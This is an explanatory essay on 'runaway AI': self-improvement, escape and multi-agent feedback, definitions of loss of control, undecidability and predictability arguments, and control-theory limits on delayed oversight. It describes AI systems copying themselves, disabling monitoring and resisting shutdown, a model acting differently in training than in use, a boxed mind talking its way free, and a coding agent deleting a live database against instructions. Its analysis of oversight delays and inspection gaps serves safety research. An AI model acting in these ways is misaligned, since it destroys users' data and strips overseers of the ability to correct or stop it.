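# Runaway AI: loss of human control and the case that unpredictability grows with speed and scale

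## What "runaway AI" means

"Runaway AI" is a popular name for artificial intelligence that acts, multiplies or improves in ways that people can neither foresee nor stop. The phrase has no settled technical meaning, and people use it for several different dangers. They usually also claim that AI systems become more likely to surprise the people responsible for them as the systems get faster, larger and more closely connected. That claim could be true of some of the dangers and false of others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

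In engineering, a runaway process is one whose output feeds back to speed it up, so that it grows until something outside it sets a limit. In an overheating lithium battery, for example, heat speeds up the chemical reactions inside the cell, the reactions give off more heat, and the temperature climbs until the cell runs out of material to react. The mechanism is a feedback loop, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as an arrangement in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Such a loop can dampen a disturbance or amplify it, and engineers call the amplifying kind positive feedback.

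In the simplest case, whether a feedback loop dies out or runs away depends on its gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each time it goes round. If a disturbance of size 1 enters a loop with a gain of 0.5, the echoes are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total disturbance never exceeds 2. With a gain of 1.1, the first few echoes are 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, which would not cause alarm, but the fiftieth is about 117 times as large as the original. No physical process grows like this forever, because eventually the fuel runs out, a fuse blows or somebody shuts a valve. Calling a process "runaway" therefore doesn't specify how far it will go before it stops, which is often what people most want to know.

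### From "explosion" to "runaway"

The idea that thinking machines might drive their own growth is older than the phrase "runaway AI". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined this happening in steps. If people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that the date would be 1978.

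Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Yet his essay opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A few pages later he values it at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes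 had been worth to the world, but concedes that "the sign is uncertain", so its value could be negative.

Good assumed that the loop has what an engineer would call a gain above 1, meaning that each machine improves on the last by enough to keep the growth going. His definition does not guarantee this. A machine might be better than any person at designing machines, but each further improvement might still take more effort than the one before, and the explosion would then fizzle out. The mathematics of self-improvement depends on whether the gain stays above 1. Good partly recognized the problem in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it had none.

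Good used the word "explosion", while the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "runaway". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought that a machine of the sort Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected the trigger to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

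In his essay, Vinge treats speed, loss of control and surprise as a single event. Good had allowed that a machine could be very fast, very clever and still obedient. Vinge did not think it would stay obedient for long, if at all, and much of the later discussion of runaway AI has followed him in treating the three together.

### Three dangers under one name

The danger Good and Vinge had in mind is **self-improvement**, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones. This is a runaway process in the full engineering sense, with research as the feedback loop and ability as the quantity that grows.

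Runaway AI can also mean **escape**, in which one system gets out of its operators' control. The system is usually an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It might copy itself onto computers that its operators do not own, or disable the tools they use to monitor it. Vinge argued for this possibility too, describing a person locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Escape resembles a runaway horse more than a runaway reaction, because nothing has to accelerate. Feedback is involved only if the escaped system makes copies that make further copies.

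AI can also run away through **interaction**, when many systems, each doing more or less what its owner wants, respond to one another in a way that speeds them all up. Researchers who study AI assistants use "runaway process" for a process accelerated by feedback loops, which typically come from the interplay of many agents in a population. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained the peacock's tail this way in 1930. Peahens prefer mates with showy tails, and that preference evolves along with the tails. Computer engineers use the term "thrashing" for what happens when programs that compete for memory force so much swapping of data that the processor slows down, which prolongs the competition. The best-known financial case is the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated selling on American stock markets set off more automated selling until a pause in trading broke the loop. *Multi-Agent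 Risks from Advanced AI* points out that feedback between agents can also drive wars and ecological collapses. Flash crashes stand out for their speed, which arises because competition pushes traders to use programs that act much faster than the people in charge of them.

Good and Vinge also wrote about connected machines. Good supposed that machines that communicated closely enough would act as one, so that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Vinge thought that a sufficiently networked world might seem to have "suddenly wakened". The present worry about interaction does not assume that machines will merge in this way or that they will be highly intelligent.

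These dangers can occur separately, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. If an ultraintelligent machine were docile, there would be an intelligence explosion without an escape. The flash crash is relevant to the interaction danger and to what happens when machines act faster than the people watching them. It involved no self-improvement and no program escaped, so it doesn't show that AI will one day redesign itself beyond human reach.

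### What it would mean to lose control

All these dangers, if severe enough, end in people losing control of something. Governments and researchers have recently tried to define loss of control, but their definitions differ.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, offers the nearest thing to an official definition. By its definition, people have lost control when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system (one that can do a wide variety of tasks, as a chatbot can) and getting control back would be either impossible or extremely costly. A stolen system that does what the thieves want doesn't meet this definition, because the thieves control it.

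In a footnote, they distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine human oversight, such as by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people and institutions come to rely on AI for so many decisions and important functions that human control wears away without any system resisting it. They analyze the active form and name three conditions it would need. People often discuss only one of these conditions.

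- **Capability.** The systems must be able to undermine control. That probably takes a combination of skills, such as concealing what they do, carrying out long plans in complicated surroundings, and blocking attempts to rein them in.
- **Propensity.** The systems must tend to use those skills harmfully. Somebody might instruct them to. The more common worry is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Malice does not come into it. In one experiment researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.
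- **Opportunity.** People must deploy the systems where they can do damage. This depends on how important the surrounding equipment is, what the system can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. An agent with the run of a cloud-computing account has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

A definition that requires control to be nearly irrecoverable is of little use to people who must deal with smaller accidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore proposed a graded scheme in a "playbook" for policymakers. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm),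 and from this drew three grades. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximal and permanent, and their example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a 2011 American government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. On their logarithmic scale of 0 to 100, this threshold is at 62 and extinction is at 100, which represents nearly 400,000 times as much damage. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, and in practice the scheme ranks scenarios by economic damage alone. It still gives a name to the broad range of outcomes between a nuisance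 and extinction, which is missing from most arguments about runaway AI.

They also compare existing definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the 2025 edition of the international report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI coding system wiped a live database after the user had explicitly told it to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European definition, but not under the international one, since people could easily take charge again. They also asked whether "no clear path" covered a situation that people could reverse only at enormous cost. The 2026 edition settles that question by including cases where regaining control is "extremely costly".

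Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature explains what it would be like to lose control without first explaining what control is. Drawing on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, they define being in control as being able to "set and get goals". This means being able to choose goals that are realistically within reach and count on reaching them, provided that the result would not have come about anyway. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, even though it can want the sun to rise tomorrow and count on it rising.

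On this account, control has four requirements. Somebody must be able to choose goals and change them. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The available interventions must be varied enough to deal with whatever happens in the surroundings, a condition that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the parts of the system must not work against each other. Control fails when any of these requirements isn't met, and AI can cause the failure without being especially intelligent or gaining control of anything itself. For example, a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI may no longer reach its goal of sound verdicts, even though no AI has taken control of the court. They conclude that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

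So broad a definition includes many ordinary failures, from a clogged court upward, and does not distinguish them by severity from the end of human government. It seems better to keep "loss of control" for the severe condition that Bengio and colleagues describe, and to use the cybernetic account for its list of what control needs. That list shows where speed and size might cause harm well before anything irreversible happens.

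### Prediction and control are different things

A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 includes unpredictability in its definition of loss of control, although the two can vary independently. According to Stix and colleagues, the bill lists several ways an AI system might escape control, ending with a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

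Unpredictability is how widely the possible outcomes spread, given what the overseer knows beforehand. The overseer is the person, team or program that watches a system and can correct or stop it. The same system may therefore be predictable to its developer but not to its user. Predictable outcomes can still be bad, as when a system makes the same mistake every time.

Astronomers might work out years ahead, to the minute, when a large asteroid will hit the Earth. If nobody can deflect it, the asteroid is predictable but uncontrolled. The reverse case is an office that a thermostat holds at 20°C, an example that Chin and colleagues use for other purposes. Nobody can forecast next month's weather hour by hour, so nobody can say whether the boiler will be running at three o'clock on a given afternoon. We can still predict that the room will be at about 20°C, because the thermostat measures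 the temperature, compares it with the target and corrects the difference, all without a forecast.

The thermostat does need enough heat and a quick enough response. Suppose the office loses one kilowatt for every degree it is warmer than the street, and the boiler can deliver 25 kilowatts. The boiler can then hold the office at 20 degrees in any weather down to −5°C. At −10°C it runs flat out and the office settles at 15 degrees. Even an exact forecast the day before would not make the office warmer. Control would also fail if the thermostat took a reading only once a day, because every correction would come hours late. The time between a system going wrong and a correction taking effect is the oversight delay. A long delay can make control fail even when the weather is just as predictable.

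So an unpredictable system can still be safe, as long as someone can notice each surprise and correct it in time. This has two limits. First, the overseer must at least be able to predict what the correction will do. A thermostat wired backwards, so that cold switches the boiler off, would make a cold house colder. Second, correction doesn't help when the harm is irreversible. Where a first mistake might be irreversible, people have to foresee it or prevent the whole class of actions it belongs to. Much of the disagreement about runaway AI is about how often AI systems will be in situations like that, and how often their mistakes can be corrected in time, as a boiler's can.

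It also matters what one is trying to predict. Four different things go by the name of unpredictable AI.

The smallest is a **single action**. Good described an early program that proved theorems in geometry. To show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, it compared the triangle with itself, taking the corners in reverse order. According to Good, the programmers would not have thought of such a good proof. The step was a surprise, but it produced the valid proof they had asked for.

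The **final outcome** of a task can be uncertain even when the individual steps are predictable. An agent may issue only familiar kinds of commands and still delete the user's database. A surprising outcome is more serious than a surprising step, because the user cares about the outcome and rarely about how the agent reached it.

A third thing to predict is **what a new model will be able to do**. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and developers decide to train one before they can examine it. Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot always tell what behaviours will emerge, partly because the training target captures only some of what they want. For instance, developers may train a model to predict the next word of a text when they want a helpful and accurate assistant.

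The last is the **collective result** of many systems acting at once. In 2010 every trading firm may have fully understood its own program, but none could have predicted from that knowledge what the programs would together do to the market.

Progress in AI may make some of these four easier to predict and others harder. A more capable agent may reach its goal more reliably but by stranger methods, which would make its outcomes easier to predict and its actions harder. The forecasting is also split among different people. Users and operators can watch actions and outcomes, and developers can test a new model before they release it. Often nobody is responsible for forecasting the collective result, since no single firm sees more than its own part.

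## Can the behaviour of a more capable system be predicted at all?

Several writers have argued that nobody can predict advanced AI, even in principle. Some rely on theorems about what one program can determine about another. Others argue that a weaker mind cannot foresee the moves of a stronger one, or that the only way to learn the result of some processes is to wait for it. If any of these arguments fully succeeded, it would matter much less whether speed and scale make AI harder to predict, because prediction would already be impossible.

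### What the halting problem rules out

A program that counts to ten halts, while one that keeps adding 1 with no stopping rule runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can always do this correctly.

Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, gives the proof in a few lines. If somebody had written the checker, they could easily write a second program, OPPOSITE, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own text. OPPOSITE halts if the checker's answer is no and loops forever if it is yes. When OPPOSITE is run on its own text, the checker's answer is about OPPOSITE itself, and OPPOSITE does the reverse. The checker is therefore wrong about OPPOSITE, so no checker can be right about every program.

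In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour, such as accepting exactly one password, and others lack it, no single checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long, which a checker can answer by counting the lines.

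Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They define containment as letting a program run only if running it would not harm people, which requires a harm checker. They show that no harm checker can be right about every program by constructing one that runs another program, sealed off from the world, and carries out a harmful instruction when that program finishes. The harm happens if and only if the inner program halts, so a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem.

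This construction is contrived, and to extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that "total containment" is impossible in principle. An earlier draft with the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) left out the word "total". The 2021 version also adds a concession that approximate methods could, at best, make the checker's error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is far stronger than that concession supports.

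Their definition of containment is also stricter than it sounds, because the gate must stop every harmful program and admit every harmless one. The theorem rules out a gate that does both, but it leaves open the possibility of one that stops every harmful program and also turns away many harmless ones because nobody has proved them safe. In the extreme case, the gate never opens. The theorem doesn't establish how useful a system could be and still get through a cautious gate, which is what matters in practice.

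### Checking one program instead of all of them

The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that people need to check only the program they intend to run, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

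Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of AI, had made the same point in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By Rice's theorem, nobody can tell whether an arbitrary system multiplies correctly, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. To promise that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles, they need to design only one such bridge, and they can leave a safety margin instead of calculating its exact strength.

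Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answered that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it did not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose, and we don't usually call them unpredictable in principle.

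The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, gives some support to both sides. A busy beaver is the simple machine that, among all machines with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before halting. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 about 40 of the five-state machines still seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. An online group of volunteers settled all of these cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can answer a question about particular machines even when no method answers it for all machines, but in this case it took decades, even though each machine had only ten instructions.

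CSER has the stronger mathematical argument, but its reply is most convincing for programs designed to be understood. Yudkowsky warned in the same chapter that AI might instead be built by accumulating working algorithms, without researchers deeply understanding how the whole works. That is closer to how developers produce today's models, which they train rather than write line by line. CSER also concedes that a program that is predictable in principle can be too complicated to predict in practice.

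*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes building AI systems so that a program can, in principle, always determine whether they are safe. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. An input of L bits has 2<sup>L</sup> possible values, and a "judge" program could in theory check the output for every one. This is infeasible in practice, because even an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues consider it more practical to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless dummy answer.

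Loops break this guarantee. A chatbot produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the chatbot's model inside another loop, which also needs a limit. Melo and colleagues want every AI system to have such a limit, but they add that halting does not make a system aligned and that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that looks at one output at a time might also approve every step of an agent's plan and miss the harm the steps do together.

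Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle. For a system that rewrites itself, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no general procedure can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. A second AI could not certify a changing system either, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs auditing.

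CSER's reply also applies here, because nobody has to approve arbitrary modifications. Developers could reject any change that lacks a proof of safety, or pause to examine each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and argues that they sacrifice generality or speed. His result does rule out a general method for certifying self-improving systems once and then leaving them alone, which is a real loss if AI systems are to design their successors.

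### Predicting a stronger player

Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting a more capable mind while writing fiction. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes this anecdote and uses chess to explain the difficulty.

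Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this into a general proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could make the same decisions and so would be equally smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

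The proof rules out predicting all of a system's decisions, but not a good many of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. Even a weak player can usually tell that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the argument to prediction "without machine aid", because anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it and read off the move. The argument fails in very simple, closed settings where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, in which no machine can beat a child who has learned the perfect strategy.

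A weaker chess player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. You might give 50% to an obvious capture and 1% to a move that gives up the queen for no visible reason. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your percentages, so you are exactly as uncertain about its next move as about Deep Blue's.

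Suppose the queen move comes up. If Deep Blue made it, you have reason to worry, because the program compared that move with the capture and rated it higher, so it has probably found something you missed. If RandomBlue made it, the move is probably a blunder, and you can take the queen. A decent amateur would expect to lose a game to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, even though the two programs' individual moves are equally hard to predict, because the amateur knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

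*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an everyday example. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can confidently predict that you will end up at the airport, even though you can't predict a single turn. You only need to believe that your friend wants you to catch your flight, knows the city and can plan a route. You don't need to know where the journey starts.

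If people know a system's goal and have reason to think it can reach it, they can predict its outcomes better than its actions. This difference grows with the system's ability. Yampolskiy recognises the contrast but still concludes that, because of unpredictability, completely safe AI will never be possible. His proof does not establish this, because people can sometimes know that an outcome is safe without knowing the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who can't imagine what moves a chess program will make still knows that it won't knock over the board.

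That reassurance depends on the program having no way to act outside the game, and it would be much weaker for an agent with access to the internet. It also requires knowing the goal precisely. The rules of chess define winning exactly, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote the search for a win into it. Developers who train a model choose the training target but must then infer what aim the model has acquired. The agent that kept going to the coin's old location had acquired the wrong one. When people are mistaken about a system's goal, greater ability makes matters worse because the system more reliably achieves something they didn't expect.

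Even if you know a system's goal, you may also be able to predict little about its side effects. A friend who is running late might drive through red lights to get you to the airport. Yampolskiy observes that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. Some prediction is possible even when the goal is unknown. He cites the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics exclude many futures, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected competing superintelligences to follow economic logic in some respects. Similarly, people who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved energy without knowing what for. Such predictions are coarse and can be unwelcome, since a machine that gathers energy for an unknown purpose may take energy that people need.

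### When the only forecast is to run the program

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. Some processes take little calculation to predict. Yudkowsky describes a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute. We can predict that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, because a hundred is even.

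The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no shortcut for predicting their outcome without working through each step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. His best-known examples are cellular automata. In the simplest ones, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines the colours in the next row from those of neighbouring cells. Wolfram holds that, for some rules, the only way to find the colour of a cell in the thousandth row is to work out all the rows before it.

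A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) goes further, arguing that most processes are unpredictable because there are fewer shortcuts than processes. A similar counting argument explains why most data cannot be compressed. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2<sup>991</sup> strings that are at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one in 500 of the long strings can be compressed by ten digits or more. Like Rice's theorem, though, these arguments cover every possible case, and the programs people build are not a random sample of those cases.

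It may also be possible to predict the facts that matter about an irreducible process without simulating every step. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, built simpler versions of irreducible cellular automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the fine detail. Similarly, an overseer might be unable to predict an agent's commands but still know that it cannot spend more than the $50 in its account.

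If there is no quicker way to predict what a system will do, people can run a copy of it and see what happens. This is as good as a forecast if the copy starts in the same state, receives the same inputs, including any random numbers, finishes in time, and can do no harm while it runs. A payroll program meets these conditions. A firm can run March's payroll on a spare computer, inspect the payments, and only then send the money.

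Testing a sealed-off copy of an AI agent is often not enough to predict how the agent will behave. An agent's inputs include replies from people and other programs, which don't exist until the agent has acted. Sealing the copy off makes the test safer, but it also changes those inputs. Melo and colleagues note that a large model could in theory do what its developers want during training and something else in use. The harm may also come after the test has ended. One six-state machine in the busy beaver contest runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps before it halts, so nobody could have discovered by watching it that it halts.

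Developers therefore have to rely on samples. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand tries. At a million uses a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 daily failures, and the estimate holds only if the trials resemble real use. Gumbau Mezquita proves that any limited testing scheme that doesn't arbitrarily reject good evidence could approve some changing system at every stage while it remained unsafe. He doesn't show that such a case is likely. Sampling is a reasonable substitute for a forecast when failures are minor and reversible, because early use then serves as a further test, but it is a poor one when the first failure could be permanent.

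### Whether speed or scale matters here

The undecidability theorems apply to programs of any speed or size. The six-state machine's instructions would fit on an index card. Size does make checking slower, since each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check would have to cover. Irreducibility does not depend on speed or scale either. A very simple rule can produce it, and a faster computer shortens the test run by the same factor as the real run.

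The chess argument depends on the gap in ability between the system and whoever is trying to predict it. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to this gap. Making a system larger can widen the gap if it makes the system more able, and experiments on real models can test how that affects the system's actions and outcomes. An overseer can narrow the gap by using other machines to help predict the system.

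## Why speed makes control harder

People may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but too late to control it. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He knew of checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He granted that people might eventually understand everything such machines do. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver may hit a wall before having time to react to it. Because people act so slowly, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

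An off switch doesn't solve this by itself. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. The operator of a fast machine can stop it, but may find out too late that it needs stopping. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This could happen even in a slow factory, because the danger depends on how long oversight is delayed relative to the time the trouble takes to grow. Control theory puts a limit on that ratio.

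### How much delay is too much

Suppose a group of trading programs amplifies any gap between a share's price and its proper value. Left alone, the gap x grows in proportion to its own size at a rate a, as a debt grows at compound interest. A supervisor trades against the gap with a force proportional to it, but always works from a reading that is out of date by a delay d. If k is the strength of the correction, the gap changes at the rate

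dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d).

With no delay, the gap closes whenever k is larger than a. With a delay, the supervisor goes on pushing for a while after the gap has closed. This opens a gap on the other side, and the price swings to and fro. On the borderline between control and failure, the swings neither die away nor grow, so x = cos(ωt), where ω measures how fast the price swings. This fits the equation only if a = k·cos(ωd) and ω = k·sin(ωd). It follows that ω/a = tan(ωd), and therefore, writing θ for ωd,

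a·d = θ / tan θ.

Tan θ is larger than θ (in radians) for any angle between zero and a right angle. At the borderline, a·d is therefore always less than 1, and any longer delay makes the swings grow. Engineers have long known that delay can ruin a correction that would otherwise work. In *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove the stronger result that no proportional correction works once the delay reaches 1/a, however strong or weak the correction.

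A quantity that grows at rate a doubles in a time T = 0.69/a, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 T. If the gap doubles every ten minutes, the supervisor has less than 14.4 minutes to notice it, decide what to do and trade. In practice the supervisor has even less time, because a correction that tolerates a delay of almost 14.4 minutes is barely stronger than the growth and closes the gap very slowly. A correction twice as strong as the growth has to arrive within 8.7 minutes, and one five times as strong within 4 minutes, because a stronger correction based on old information overshoots more.

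Suppose the supervisor corrects at twice the growth rate and takes six minutes, which is quick enough. If the programs then run twice as fast while the supervisor stays as quick and careful as before, the gap doubles in five minutes, the limit falls to 4.4 minutes, and the price swings more and more widely.

Overseers who check at intervals face a similar problem. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who passes a door every three minutes and leaves it unwatched for two and a half. The guard will catch a burglar who needs five minutes to force the lock, but one who needs two can finish while the door is unwatched.

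### Late shutdowns and good forecasts

The 1.44 T limit applies to a process that people have to steer. If they can stop it instead, a response slower than the limit still works as long as it comes before the harm. Suppose a program copies itself, the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, and the network fails at about 1,000 copies, which takes ten doublings, or 100 minutes. An operator who needs an hour to respond finds 64 copies and deletes them, even though an hour is about four times the steering limit. If the copies double every minute, the network fails after ten minutes, and the same operator is 50 minutes late. Better detection helps less than one might expect, because noticing the problem at half the size gains only one doubling time.

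The shutdown itself must also be safe. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks, *Ironies of Automation*, recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. But a crew cannot switch off an aircraft in flight, so someone or something has to stabilise it. An organisation that has handed its payments or hospital rotas to AI agents may be in a similar position.

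People can also control a process despite a long delay if they can forecast how the process will behave. The supervisor can then base each correction on the gap expected when it takes effect, instead of the gap at the last reading. This requires a reading of the present state, a model of how the gap grows, and a record of corrections that have not yet taken effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues use this kind of predictor to overcome the delay. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) gives a correction for the unstable part of a process resembling heat spreading along a rod, and it works for any delay, provided that the model is exact.

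Readings are never exact, though, and delay magnifies their errors. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain this with a person balancing a stick on their palm. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster. If the stick's lean grows at rate a and the person responds after a delay d, then in the worst case errors in what the person sees are multiplied by at least e<sup>ad</sup>, whatever strategy the brain uses. With the 0.3-second delay that Leong and Doyle take as typical, the factor for someone watching the top of a light stick is about 2.6 if the stick is 1.5 metres long and about 6.5 if it is a quarter as long.

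The error doubles with every doubling time of delay. If a problem doubles every ten minutes and the response takes an hour, the error grows by a factor of 64, so a 1% error in the reading can become a 64% error in the correction.

A controller's model of a system matters as much as its readings. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, according to which a good controller must have a good model of what it controls. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, infers that control will be imperfect if a system is more complex than the controller's model of it. Manheim also writes that the speed of advanced AI systems is "almost certainly beyond the point of feasible human control", but gives no measurements of either the systems or the people. Imperfect control may still be enough. An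 office thermostat works without a forecast because the room cools slowly between readings. A faster process can change too much between readings, so controlling it depends on prediction.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Physicists call the rate of growth the Lyapunov exponent and write it λ. An initial error is multiplied by e<sup>λt</sup> after a time t, and the forecast fails when the error exceeds whatever the forecaster can tolerate. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject, therefore give the prediction horizon as roughly

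(1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose that λ is 1 per hour, the initial error is 0.1% and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 10%. The ratio of the two errors is 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, and the forecast stays within the tolerance for 4.6 hours. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend this only to 11.5 hours. Boffetta and colleagues point out that the horizon depends mainly on λ and very little on measurement accuracy.

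If the same process runs ten times faster, λ becomes 10 per hour and the horizon shrinks to 28 minutes. To restore the 4.6-hour horizon through better measurement, the forecaster would have to reduce the initial error from a hundredth of the tolerance to 10⁻²⁰ of it. But the forecast still covers the same number of steps. If the process originally took 1,000 steps an hour and now takes 10,000, the horizon is 4,600 steps at either speed.

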